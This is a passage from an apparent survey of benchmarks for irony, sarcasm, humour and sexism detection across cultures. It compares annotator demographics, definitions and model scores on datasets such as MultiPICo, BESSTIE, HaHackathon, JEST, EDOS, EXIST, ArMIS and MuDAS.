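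Models matched no country's raters closely. On English posts, the correlation between GPT-3.5's answers and the raters' average label was 0.25 for British raters, 0.22 for Americans and Australians, and 0.20 for the Irish and Indians. Casola and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 agreed better with young raters, with a correlation of 0.27 in English compared with 0.22 for older raters. Group size may explain much of this gap, because most raters were under 42 and averaging more labels reduces noise. Consistent with this, the correlation was 0.24 for Generation Y and 0.23 for Generation Z, but 0.27 for the two combined.

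The researchers also gave PolyLM, an open model, prompts such as "You are British". On the English texts, this changed its F-score against the labels from annotators of the named nationality by less than 0.02 for each of the five countries. Both models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Australian, Indian and British sarcasm

For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) took comments from Australian, Indian and British Reddit forums and had native speakers of each variety of English label the comments in their own variety. They then trained nine models on each variety and tested them on further comments from it. The score is the average of two F-scores, one for sarcastic comments and one for the rest.

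| Variety | Training comments | Share sarcastic | Average score of nine models | Score for never answering "sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 1,763 | 42% | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| British | 1,007 | 22% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Indian | 1,686 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The models' average scores for detecting British and Indian sarcasm differ by only 0.02, although Srirag and colleagues write that the models do significantly worse on Indian English, "particularly in sarcasm detection". The gap is larger when the models classify comments as positive or negative. On that task they averaged 0.78 on both Australian and British Reddit and 0.69 on Indian Reddit.

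The amount of training data explains the sarcasm scores about as well as culture does. The models had about 740 sarcastic examples in Australian English but only about 220 in each of the other varieties. The Indian comments were also the shortest, averaging 27 words compared with 52 for the Australian ones, so they gave the models less context.

The researchers trained Mistral, one of the two best models, on one variety and tested it on the others. The training improved its recognition of sarcasm in that variety but worsened it in the other two. Its ability to tell positive comments from negative ones carried over with little loss. Srirag and colleagues take this as evidence that sarcasm depends on each country's language and culture.

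Different rates of sarcasm could produce the same result. A model trained on Australian comments, where the rate is 42%, will probably label too many Indian comments as sarcastic, because the rate there is 13%. The rates may reflect national habits, but the forums also covered different subjects, including Australian politics and Bollywood gossip, and the raters may have differed in how readily they called a comment sarcastic. Having Indian raters label some of the Australian comments, and Australian raters some of the Indian ones, would help to separate these explanations.

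The varieties were also hard to tell apart. An Indian and a British annotator guessed where 300 reviews and comments came from, and the kappa between their guesses was only 0.26, though they agreed more often on Indian texts than on the rest.

*Nek Minit* (2025), a follow-up on the Australian and Indian texts, reports that a prompt designed to make models reason about the speaker's meaning helped them find the necessary context. But it tested detection only on sarcastic texts, so a model that labelled every text sarcastic would have got a perfect score.

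### Scoring a model against every vote

The raters split two against two on the reply about Zeus, so it has no majority label. A conventional benchmark would have to drop it or use a rule to break the tie. Perspectivist scoring keeps all four answers and compares the model with them in two ways.

One way uses a soft label, which gives the share of raters who chose each answer. For this reply it is 0.5 for "ironic" and 0.5 for "not ironic". If a model predicts 0.7 and 0.3, add up the differences:

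|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.4.

This is the Manhattan distance. With two possible answers, it is twice the error in the predicted share, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a completely wrong one.

The other way requires the model to predict each person's answer. Suppose it predicts "ironic" for both men and one of the women, and "not ironic" for the other woman. It is wrong about one of the four people, an error rate of 0.25. Averaging one rater's errors over all the replies she judged shows how well the model predicts her answers.

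A model's score for predicting vote shares can differ completely from its score for predicting individual raters. Suppose two women label a post "not ironic" and two men label it "ironic". A model that predicts the reverse gets the vote shares exactly right, with a distance of 0, but is wrong about every rater. If the split followed nationality instead of gender, the model would still score perfectly on vote shares while attributing each country's view to the other.

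### What the LeWiDi-2025 teams could predict

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that used both scores on MultiPICo and three other datasets. Fifteen teams took part, though not all worked on MultiPICo. The table lists some of the MultiPICo results, with its nine languages combined. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

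| Team or baseline | Distance from vote shares | Error rate for individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.289 |
| PromotionGo | 0.428 | – |
| McMaster | 0.439 | 0.311 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.300 |
| Most frequent answer | 0.518 | 0.316 |
| Random answer | 0.687 | 0.499 |

The best system's prediction of a reply's vote share was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for a baseline that always predicted the most common split. Chance limits how low this error can go. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would call a reply ironic. A model that predicts exactly 30% will still miss the vote share of a random five-person panel by 17 points on average, which is a distance of 0.35. The best system's distance of 0.422 may therefore be closer to the achievable minimum than it looks.

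Predicting individual raters' answers was much harder. The best system got 71% right, compared with 68% for always choosing the most frequent answer. Only Opt-ICL did significantly better than this baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made the task difficult.

Knowing raters' demographics did little to help models predict their answers. Opt-ICL gave a large language model as many of each rater's earlier answers as possible, along with demographic details. The earlier answers brought large gains across the datasets, but the demographics made almost no difference. PromotionGo used no information about the raters and still tied with Opt-ICL for first place on vote shares.

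McMaster's smaller model benefited from demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity, but it still didn't predict individual raters significantly better than the baseline. A rater's earlier answers can show how readily that person calls something ironic, and people of the same age and nationality may differ in this.

Everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data, so these results concern raters whose earlier answers the systems had seen. Demographics might help more with a new rater, when a developer may know only the person's country and age. The competition didn't test this, and its combined score for nine languages doesn't show whether the systems predicted raters from some countries better than others.

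## Humour: who rates the jokes

A reader can see that a text is meant as a joke without understanding it, or understand it without finding it funny. The raters for HaHackathon, one of the two humour datasets in SocKET, were all American. They judged separately whether a text was a joke and how funny it was, and could answer that they didn't get it.

### Twenty Americans per text

*SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) used 8,000 tweets and another 2,000 texts from a collection of short jokes. The researchers recruited raters on Prolific who were US citizens and native English speakers. Five people from each of four age groups (18–25, 26–40, 41–55 and 56–70) judged each text, for a total of about 20 judgements. The researchers chose texts and raters from the same country so that missing cultural knowledge would not affect the labels. They also removed tweets about US politics,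 the pandemic and television characters, because topical jokes soon become hard to understand.

Raters first said whether the text was intended to be humorous, going by signs such as a punchline or absurd content rather than by whether it amused them. Those who said yes then rated how funny it was from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it". A text counts as humorous if at least half its raters said yes. Its funniness score is the average rating from the raters who said yes, with "I don't get it" counted as 0. It counts as controversial if the variance of its ratings is above the median of 1.79.

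The raters largely agreed on what was a joke (Krippendorff's alpha 0.74) but hardly at all on how funny it was (0.12). Part of the agreement on what was a joke comes from a quality check, in which the researchers discarded the 301 of 2,364 rating sessions where people had recognised fewer than 60% of the texts from the joke collection as jokes. This probably removed careless workers among the Americans, but in other countries the same check could also remove careful people who don't recognise American jokes.

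The best system in the 2021 competition matched the humorous/not humorous label on 98% of texts, but such a score may be weak evidence of understanding. In *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Humor Detection and Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Epprecht (2025) found that models scored unexpectedly high at detecting German and Japanese jokes. To check whether the models were relying on form, Epprecht added ordinary texts that resembled jokes in length, punctuation and dialogue format.

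The best system's typical error in predicting funniness ratings was 0.50 points. With a variance of 1.79 and 20 raters per text, the average ratings of two American panels would differ by about √(2 × 1.79/20) = 0.42 points. The raters agreed so little that most texts have similar averages, so always guessing the overall average would miss by only about 0.6 points. The best system therefore did better than a constant guess, but not quite as well as a second panel would.

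Predicting controversy was harder still. Five of the leading teams had an accuracy of 45.4% and an F-score of 0.62, the same scores they would have got by calling every text controversial. The winning F-score was 0.63. These systems could predict the average American's rating to some extent, but not which texts Americans would disagree about.

### Small differences between men and women

*Don't Take it Personally*, a follow-up by Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), compared the raters by age and gender. The table covers the texts from the joke collection, all of which were meant to be funny.

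| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Not meant to be humorous | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| "I don't get it" | 5.8% | 7.4% |

Men and women recognised jokes equally well, and age made no significant difference. Women said more often that they didn't get a joke, though they may only have been more willing to admit it. Men rated the texts as somewhat funnier. Their average rating for a text was higher than the women's in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

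Raters aged 56 to 70 chose "I don't get it" most often and those aged 26 to 40 least often, but in another test the difference between age groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Women tended to find a text less funny if they thought it generally offensive, while men did so mainly if it offended them personally. Offence was also more strongly linked to lower funniness ratings among older raters.

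One of the jokes shows that recognising a joke, understanding it and finding it funny are separate things. It is a riddle about what a Jewish pirate says when he hears that his wife has died, and the answer is "Argh, shiva me timbers". Anyone familiar with riddles can tell from the question-and-answer form that this is a joke. To understand it, a reader has to know the stock pirate phrase "shiver me timbers" and that shiva is the Jewish period of mourning. Men and women both rated its funniness at only 1.6 on average.

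### When a joke depends on the news

The other humour dataset in SocKET uses news headlines, whereas HaHackathon removed topical jokes. According to Meaney and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues collected the headlines, asked people to turn each into a joke with a small edit, and had others rate how funny the results were. Toplyn and Amir write in *JEST*, a 2026 humour benchmark, that the judges were Mechanical Turk workers and researchers without expertise in comedy.

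The edited headline "President vows to cut hair" works as a joke wherever politicians promise to cut taxes. But an edit to a headline about a particular American senator or bill will amuse only people who remember the story. A low rating can come from a reader who missed the reference or from one who understood it and wasn't amused, and the average ratings used to train a model don't separate the two cases.

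HaHackathon's funniness score has the same problem. Raters could say that they didn't get a joke, but that answer counts as 0 in the average. Suppose that American raters all understand a joke and give it an average of 3. If half the raters in another country miss the reference and the others enjoy the joke as much as the Americans did, it will score 1.5 there. Researchers who looked only at the averages might conclude that the two countries have different tastes.

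### What should vary most with culture

Whether people get a joke's reference should vary most between cultures, because it depends on what they have learned where they live. Indian linguists, for example, had to look up Terri Schiavo before they could judge American sarcasm. Recognising an attempt at a joke should vary less, since many formats, such as the riddle, are common to many countries. Taste is harder to predict. The American raters differed so much among themselves that a real national difference in taste could be hard to detect.

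There is some evidence that average enjoyment of jokes differs little between cultures. PsyPost's *Cultural tightness reduces a person's ability to be funny* reports on a study of 441 people from three countries the researchers classed as "tight", meaning they have strict social norms (China, India and Norway), and two they classed as "loose" (the United States and Australia). Participants from the tight cultures wrote less funny captions for a photo than the others did, but rated eight jokes only very slightly lower.

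This is evidence against a large difference in how easily people are amused. It is weaker evidence on whether they find the same things funny, because two countries can give eight jokes the same average rating while preferring different ones. Researchers who need jokes for five countries are also unlikely to choose ones that require much local knowledge, so the study probably left out the humour that should vary most.

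### Spanish tweets

The Spanish HAHA tasks of 2018 and 2019 shared an organiser and much of their design with HaHackathon. Systems had to decide whether a tweet was humorous and predict its average funniness. The organisers collected tweets from more than fifty humorous accounts. Toplyn and Amir describe the raters as volunteers who visited a web page. Volunteers who seek out such a page may like jokes more than paid workers do, and they could have lived in any Spanish-speaking country.

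The *Call for Participation for HAHA at IberLEF 2021* added questions about how a joke works and whom it makes fun of. These could help locate a cultural difference, because two groups may agree on a joke's target but not on whether the joke is funny. SPARROW, a multilingual benchmark, has humour scores in four languages and allows a more direct comparison with English.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, describe an encouraging result for Croatian tweets: a model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. How impressive this is depends on how well the raters agreed. To match the Americans' agreement with each other on funniness, a model would need an alpha of only 0.12.

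### Explaining Chinese jokes

*Chumor 2.0* (He, He et al., 2025) tests whether models understand jokes, without asking whether the jokes are funny. The researchers collected Chinese jokes from Ruo Zhi Ba, an online forum, and had GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4 Turbo explain them. Five of the researchers, all native Chinese speakers, voted on whether each explanation covered the joke fully. The tested models then had to make the same judgement for more than 3,300 explanations.

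Ten models from 2024 scored between 45% and 60%. ERNIE 4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, so the Chinese model had no advantage over the American one. Three native speakers who had not worked on the project averaged 78% on a sample of 200, so they disagreed with the answer key more than one time in five, even though they share a language with the people who wrote it.

The models did even worse than these figures suggest, because rejecting every explanation would have scored 56%. But some of their errors may come from leniency rather than missing the joke. GPT-4o accepted 80% of the explanations that He and colleagues had judged incomplete. In one case it noticed a pun that the explanation had left out, but accepted the explanation anyway. The researchers also had native speakers compare the models' own explanations with ones written by a member of the team. GPT-4o's explanations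 won 6% of the time and ERNIE's 5%, which is stronger evidence that the models often failed to get the joke.

Two of the jokes differ in how much cultural knowledge they require. In one, a man gets hair extensions in the first lunar month and his uncle comes back to life. The joke reverses a Chinese superstition that a haircut in that month will kill one's uncle, so it makes no sense to anyone who hasn't heard of the superstition. In the other, a bailiff standing in the dock whispers to his colleague that the suspect is right between them. This joke is just as funny in English.

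If cultural knowledge were the models' main problem, they should do worst on jokes like the one about the uncle. The table averages the ten models' scores on the 200 jokes that He and colleagues sorted by type. It leaves out two types with only a few jokes.

| Type of joke | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Situational, such as the bailiff | 65% |
| Cultural, such as the uncle | 55% |
| Puns on double meanings | 55% |
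| Puns on words that sound alike | 47% |

The models found cultural jokes harder than situational ones, but no harder than puns. They did worst on words that sound alike, though there were only about 20 of those, so the exact figure is uncertain. A low score on Chinese humour can therefore reflect trouble with the sounds of the language as well as ignorance of the culture.

More recently, *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) tested how well models write xiehouyu, two-part Chinese sayings in which the second part resolves the first like the answer to a riddle. Sayings written by people averaged 2.26 for funniness, compared with 1.62 for OpenAI's o1 and 1.47 for China's DeepSeek-R1. The gap between people and models is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the American and Chinese models could be. The study suggests that the models' sayings were less funny partly because they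 drew on general knowledge such as physics, whereas traditional ones use folklore and vulgar humour.

### Japanese answers, rated by people and models

In the Japanese game of oogiri, players give a funny answer to a prompt. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took 200 prompts from two websites, along with human answers that had received the most votes, the fewest or an average number. Three models wrote answers to the same prompts. Four native Japanese speakers and the models then rated each answer for funniness from 0 to 4.

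| Answer | Japanese raters | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Popular answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Deliberately serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

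The Japanese raters found Gemini's answers about as funny as an average player's, and the difference of 0.11 could be due to chance. The models were much worse at judging funniness, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.17 to 0.27. Noise in the human ratings can't explain figures this low, because a perfect model could reach about 0.6 even if the Japanese raters agreed with one another as little as the Americans did in HaHackathon.

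In the last two rows of the table, the American models distinguished attempts at humour from serious answers, but they also gave high marks to jokes that had nothing to do with the prompt and would probably puzzle readers in any country. This suggests that the models detected jokes without checking whether the jokes made sense as answers, which is a more basic problem than a mismatch with Japanese taste.

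Sakabe and colleagues instead emphasise that, for the Japanese raters, funniness went most closely with what the paper calls empathy, meaning how easily a reader can relate to the answer, while for the models it went with novelty. One prompt asked for something to say while tearing up a coupon. A popular human answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" The raters gave it 2.00, and gave 0.75 to GPT-4.1's remark that the coupon now had zero calories. The funeral joke needs no knowledge of Japan, so the preference for relatable answers may not be particularly Japanese, but nobody outside Japan rated the answers to test this.

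Website votes can also be a poor measure of taste. On one of the two sites, voters could see how many votes each answer already had, which may have drawn more votes to popular answers. *Oogiri-Master* (2025) has about 100 answers per prompt and avoids this problem by using about 100 judges who couldn't see one another's ratings. With that many judges, the averages should be stable even if individuals disagree widely.

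The weak correlations are a reason for caution about *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard on which language models, not people, judge the jokes. Newer models may be better judges than the three from 2025, but such a leaderboard still needs checking against human ratings in each language it covers.

### Seven professional joke writers

JEST replaced crowd workers with professionals. Toplyn and Amir asked seven writers, with more than 120 years' combined experience of writing jokes for US television, to rate 80 short texts from 0 ("not funny") to 3 ("very funny"). ChatGPT wrote the first sentence of each text. A joke-writing program wrote most of the second sentences, and ChatGPT wrote ordinary, unfunny ones for the rest.

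Toplyn and Amir preferred professionals because earlier research had found lay people to be poor judges of creative work. They also asked the writers to predict how funny typical American adults would find a joke, so a writer could dislike a joke and still rate it 3. HaHackathon's raters instead said how funny they found a text themselves.

JEST shows how much labels can differ among experts of one nationality. The strictest writer gave an average rating of 0.35 and the most generous 1.74. Toplyn and Amir based the final labels on the three writers who spread their ratings most evenly. These three were also among the more generous. JEST doesn't measure how far experts and the public differ, because no ordinary Americans rated the same texts.

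| Majority label | All seven writers | The three selected |
|---|---|---|
| Not funny | 41% | 25% |
| Somewhat funny | 20% | 20% |
| Funny | 21% | 20% |
| Very funny | 18% | 35% |

Choosing three of the seven nearly doubled the share of "very funny" texts. But the order of the texts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of averages. A gap between two countries' average ratings may therefore mean only that one had more generous raters, as may be the case with the higher politeness scores in Japanese.

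OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best of seven models, with a kappa of 0.74 (in a version that penalises large misses more than small ones) and a correlation of 0.78 with the final labels. Toplyn and Amir take this as substantial agreement with experts on funniness. But a program that could spot jokes without telling good ones from weak ones would do about as well. If it gave 0 to every text labelled "not funny" and 2 to all the others, its kappa with the labels in the right-hand column would be 0.75 and its correlation 0.78. GPT-5.1 may well have done more than this, but we can't tell from the overall scores. A fairer test of taste would leave out the texts that aren't jokes.

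A model may need little data to learn a particular audience's taste. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues report that a small amount of human feedback, together with other improvements, brought models to expert level at ranking captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. If this also works for other audiences, a low score abroad might be fairly easy to correct if people there supply the ratings.

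### How often studies describe their raters

HaHackathon reports its raters' nationality, language and ages, which is unusual in humour research. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) reviewed 17 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which people evaluated computer-generated humour, irony or sarcasm.

| Information about the evaluators | Papers, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited them | 12 |
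| How well they agreed | 9 |
| Any demographic details | 7 |
| Command of the language | 4 |
| Location or nationality | 4 |
| Education | 1 |
| Age, gender or social class | 0 |

All 12 papers that described recruitment used crowdsourcing, nine of them on Mechanical Turk. The review is small and covers evaluations of systems, not the making of datasets. Still, 24% of its papers report the annotators' command of the language, the same share that Kunilovskaya and colleagues found across annotation tasks in general. So humour researchers seem no more likely than others to report it, although their results may depend on it more.

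Even the papers that gave details were often vague. One described its two evaluators as having a better understanding of "socio-cultural diversities". Another used Prolific annotators who all lived in one country, but printed "(country)" in place of its name.

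## Sexism: definitions and raters in English, Spanish and Arabic datasets

Researchers who build sexism datasets usually define sexism and describe their raters, so both can be compared across datasets. SocKET's overview is an exception, as it leaves the "sexyn" label undefined. The three datasets compared here are EDOS, a set of English posts; EXIST, a yearly competition in English and Spanish; and ArMIS, a small collection of Arabic tweets.

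### Three definitions

Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) introduced EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. They define sexist content as any implicit or explicit abuse directed at women because of their gender, or because of their gender combined with another attribute, such as being Black or Muslim. They divide it into four categories and 11 narrower types.

| Category | Types | Share of sexist posts |
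|---|---|---|
| Threats | threats of harm; encouraging harm | 9% |
| Derogation | negative descriptions; expressions of hatred; dehumanising or sexually objectifying attacks | 47% |
| Animosity | casual gendered slurs; claims of natural differences between the sexes; backhanded compliments; condescending advice | 34% |
| Prejudiced discussion | defending the mistreatment of individual women; defending discrimination against women in general | 10% |

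The word "abuse" suggests hostility, but the animosity category also includes "benevolent" sexism, which presents a belittling idea as a compliment.

EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks) has a wider definition of sexism than EDOS. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) defines a tweet as "sexist" if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. A second task separates these tweets by the author's intention, and a third sorts them into five categories, such as objectification and sexual violence. A tweet complaining that the woman, as usual, gave up her job for the family is therefore labelled sexist in EXIST, while in EDOS it would count as counter-speech and be labelled not sexist.

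This difference alone can lower a score. Suppose a quarter of the tweets labelled sexist in EXIST only report or criticise sexism. A model that follows the EDOS definition perfectly will miss all of them and get an F-score of 0.86, even if all the raters share a culture.

For *ArMIS*, Almanea and Poesio (2022) asked Arabic-speaking raters about misogyny, using instructions from an earlier series of competitions on English, Italian and Spanish tweets. The instructions define a text as misogynistic if it expresses hatred of women, which includes discrediting, stereotyping, objectifying, harassing or threatening them. Almanea and Poesio used this definition from work on European languages even though they had found many signs that misogyny takes a different form in Arabic. Mulki and Ghanem (2021) used the same categories in *Let-Mi*, a dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets, but added "damning",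 which means asking God to hurt a woman.

### Praise for women as natural carers

The table applies the three written definitions to four invented statements. Actual raters might apply them differently.

| Statement | EDOS | EXIST | ArMIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are too stupid for any job but housework." | sexist | sexist | misogynistic |
| "Women are natural carers." | sexist | sexist | probably not misogynistic |
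| "My aunt is a wonderful carer." | not sexist | not sexist | not misogynistic |
| "He says women are natural carers, so I do all the work." | not sexist | sexist | not misogynistic |

In EDOS, the second statement fits the type for claims of natural differences between men and women. EXIST's 2026 guidelines cover it almost explicitly, since their stereotyping category includes the idea that women are better suited to being a "family caregiver", "tender" or "loving". The ArMIS instructions also mention stereotypes, but as a form of hatred, and the statement sounds like praise, so a rater could decide either way. When other researchers adapted the same scheme for Danish, they had to add a separate label for benevolent sexism.

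Small changes in wording can matter even in English. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) uses instructions close to those of EDOS but defines sexism as "any abuse or negative sentiment" directed at women because of their gender. A rater who takes this literally might label the remark about carers as not sexist, because its sentiment is positive.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) introduces MuDAS, an Arabic dataset whose definition of sexism is based on the one in EDOS. Its guidelines count "A woman is a jewel; a man must guard and protect her" as sexist, but not praise for a particular woman's success. The different result for ArMIS is therefore not due to the Arabic language. Whether benevolent sexism counts depends on the guidelines a team adopts, so a model that labels the remark about carers as sexist could be right on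 one Arabic dataset and wrong on another.

### Who applied the definitions

*MISO-BR* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian Portuguese dataset, follows earlier Danish work in arguing that a dataset's definition of misogyny includes who its raters are and how they were trained. The three main datasets differ in their raters' identity and training at least as much as in the wording of their definitions.

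| | EDOS | EXIST tweets | ArMIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 20,000 posts from Reddit and Gab | 10,034 tweets | 964 tweets |
| Raters | 19 women living in the UK | 348 for the English training tweets, 390 for the Spanish ones | two women and one man |
| Judgements per text | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| If raters disagreed | experts chose the label | all answers kept | all answers kept |

Kirk and colleagues chose women as raters because sexist posts target women. Candidates had to pass a 200-post test, and those who passed practised on several pilot tasks. Of the 12 raters, out of 19, who later answered a survey about themselves, seven were British and 11 were aged 30 or under. If a post's three raters disagreed on whether it was sexist, the decision went to four experts, who were two women from the research team and its two most experienced raters. EDOS labels therefore reflect how trained raters applied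 one set of rules rather than what British women in general consider sexist.

In 2023, EXIST began to keep every rater's answer. The organisers recruited six people per tweet through Prolific and, according to Bazaid and Zubiaga, chose them to vary in gender and age. *Bilingual Sexism Classification* (2024) adds that the data include each rater's country, education and ethnicity. Researchers can therefore compare countries, but the organisers didn't balance the panels by country.

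Raters who read English tweets under the same guidelines had very different thresholds for sexism. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that English raters called between 10.5% and 93% of their tweets sexist, with an average of 42%. Each rater judged about 57 tweets. If they all had the same threshold and the batches were random, nearly all of them would fall between 22% and 61%.

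For conventional scoring, a tweet needs at least four of the six votes for a label, and the organisers leave out ties. A tweet that divides the population evenly has a 31% chance of being left out, and otherwise its label is decided by chance. EXIST also scores how well systems predict the shares of votes. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that the team that ranked first on conventional scoring in 2023 came 14th to 16th on this measure.

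The TikTok videos added in 2025 had different raters, eight students who worked in pairs of one man and one woman. The 2026 edition dropped tweets and used only memes and videos, with recordings of viewers' eye movements, heart rate and brain activity. These recordings may show that a video affected someone, but not whether it was sexist.

### Belief and gender in ArMIS

Almanea and Poesio chose raters by religious belief because of a dispute within Saudi Arabia. Reforms there had allowed women to drive and hold senior government posts, and online debate about the reforms often turned abusive. The researchers suspected that conservative and liberal Muslims would disagree about which tweets were misogynistic, and that men and women might too. Their three raters were a woman who described her beliefs as liberal, a woman who described hers as moderate, and a conservative man.

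Kappa was 0.57 between the two women, 0.55 between the moderate woman and the man, and 0.44 between the liberal woman and the man. These values correspond to agreement on about 80%, 78% and 74% of the tweets. The man and the liberal woman differed in more than strictness, since he alone marked roughly 180 tweets as misogynistic and she alone marked about 70.

The researchers then gave 11 especially controversial tweets to 32 other people. The table shows how often each group answered "misogynistic".

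| | Liberal | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three raters, all 964 tweets | 32% | 46% | 44% |
| 32 raters, 11 controversial tweets | 80% | 72% | 39% |

The liberal rater marked the fewest tweets in the main dataset, but liberals marked the most in the follow-up. The 11 tweets may be unusual, or the original rater may not be typical of liberals. Either way, one person's labels are a poor guide to what a group thinks. The follow-up also had only five liberals and three conservatives, all three of them men.

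Almanea and Poesio conclude that belief affects these judgements and find no significant effect of gender. In the follow-up, moderate women called the tweets misogynistic 71% of the time and moderate men 73%. Mulki and Ghanem suggest that gender matters, because their two female raters agreed with each other (kappa 0.86) more than either did with the male rater (0.82 and 0.81). With only one man, this could just as well be a personal difference.

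### Do models carry the definition across languages?

Scores on EDOS are high for the yes/no question. The best system in the 2023 competition had an F-score of 0.875, averaged over the two labels, and *Explaining Matters* (2025) reports 0.877. On the 11 types, the best score rose from 0.56 to 0.60. Part of the remaining error comes from wrong labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 posts that all ten leading systems had got wrong, and judged that 24 were mislabelled.

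MuDAS allows a rough test of whether a model can apply much the same definition in another language. It has 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers labelled all the comments in their own dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga required raters to be nationals of the country, born there and still living there, which would have excluded EPIC's Indian raters, who all lived abroad. They introduced this rule after a first pilot in which some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. Those participants included a person of another nationality and a national who was born and lived outside the region.

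The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the raters' definition and a few labelled examples. They compared it with AraBERT, a small Arabic model trained on the labels, and with four language models built for Arabic. The table gives F-scores averaged over the two labels. The last column, calculated from the raters' votes, gives the score one of the three raters would get against their majority. This score is somewhat inflated because the rater's own vote is part of the majority.

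| Dialect | GPT-5.6 Terra | AraBERT | Best of four Arabic language models | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Egyptian | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Moroccan | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.6 Terra matched the Arabic raters at least as well as a model trained on more than a thousand of their labels per dialect. This is good evidence that much of the definition of sexism carries over to Arabic. The models built for Arabic matched the raters less well. English prompts gave higher scores than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, though the prompt language made little difference for GPT-5.6 Terra. Prompting in Persian, by contrast, improved every model on taarof.

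Egyptian was the hardest dialect for GPT-5.6 Terra, although the Egyptian raters agreed with each other most. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither the mix of sexist and disputed comments nor the strength of the dialect explained most of the gap between Egyptian and the other dialects. The Egyptian raters may have judged sexism by a different standard, or the model may have understood the Egyptian comments less well. Each dialect had its own texts and its own three raters, so the scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

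Between 71% and 86% of the model's mistakes were comments that it labelled sexist and most of the raters did not. In one analysis, the researchers examined 89 such comments that AraBERT and a similar model had classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or rules about modesty, and all three raters had labelled 23 of the 35 not sexist. One Egyptian comment told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. But when comments policed women's modesty, the raters labelled them sexist.

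GPT-5.6 Terra may be biased against religious content, or it may have applied the definition more literally than the raters did. The definition includes discrimination, and a dress rule that applies only to women arguably discriminates against them. Bazaid and Zubiaga say they can't tell from their data whether the cause is bias or a different reading of gender norms.

### One standard or local standards

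Kirk and colleagues asked raters to apply the guidelines and set aside their own beliefs, an approach called prescriptive annotation. Someone who wants one standard everywhere can extend this reasoning across cultures and argue that a text that demeans women does so whether or not most people nearby approve of it. In the ArMIS follow-up, conservative raters called the controversial tweets misogynistic only 39% of the time. A panel of people like them would pass many tweets that liberals and moderates condemned, and a filter trained on its labels would leave those tweets online. On this view, the local majority's answer may reflect the prejudice that the benchmark is meant to detect, so it is no reason to change the label.

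The main difficulty for this position is that somebody has to write the standard. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their definition and its application rest on few cultural viewpoints, mainly Western and English-speaking. They add that people "may legitimately disagree in where to draw the line". Even with an agreed definition, the hijab comment has no obvious label, because one reader may see unequal treatment of women and another may see a Muslim woman describing a duty she accepts.

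Defenders of local standards argue that a text harms people through what they understand by it, which depends on how the words are used where they live. An insult that attacks women in one country may be an ordinary swear word in another. A prayer that God will hurt someone may read as a figure of speech to an outsider but as a serious attack to the woman who receives it. Outsiders who go by the literal wording can therefore miss local forms of abuse and remove comments that nobody involved finds demeaning.

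This explains cases where raters disagree because they understand a text differently. In the MuDAS error analysis, six of the 14 sexist comments that every system missed depended on the video or the surrounding discussion. A rater who knows the dialect and has seen the thread can judge such comments better. Supporters of a single standard can accept this, because they can apply the same rule everywhere and still rely on local people to explain what a comment means.

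The two positions conflict when people understand a comment the same way but disagree about whether it is sexist. One Saudi comment said that a wife's duty is "obedience and raising the children". Two raters called it sexist and one did not, though the third probably understood it. Those who want one standard can say that this rater misapplied or rejected the definition. But all three raters are Saudi, so anyone who wants local standards has to say whose standard is the local one.

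Disagreement of this kind is common within countries. The three Moroccan raters called 33%, 54% and 55% of the same comments sexist, or close to it. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. If that also holds for sexism, Moroccans may hold several different standards, which people in other countries share. A vote of three people can't establish which standard is most common in Morocco or which is right.

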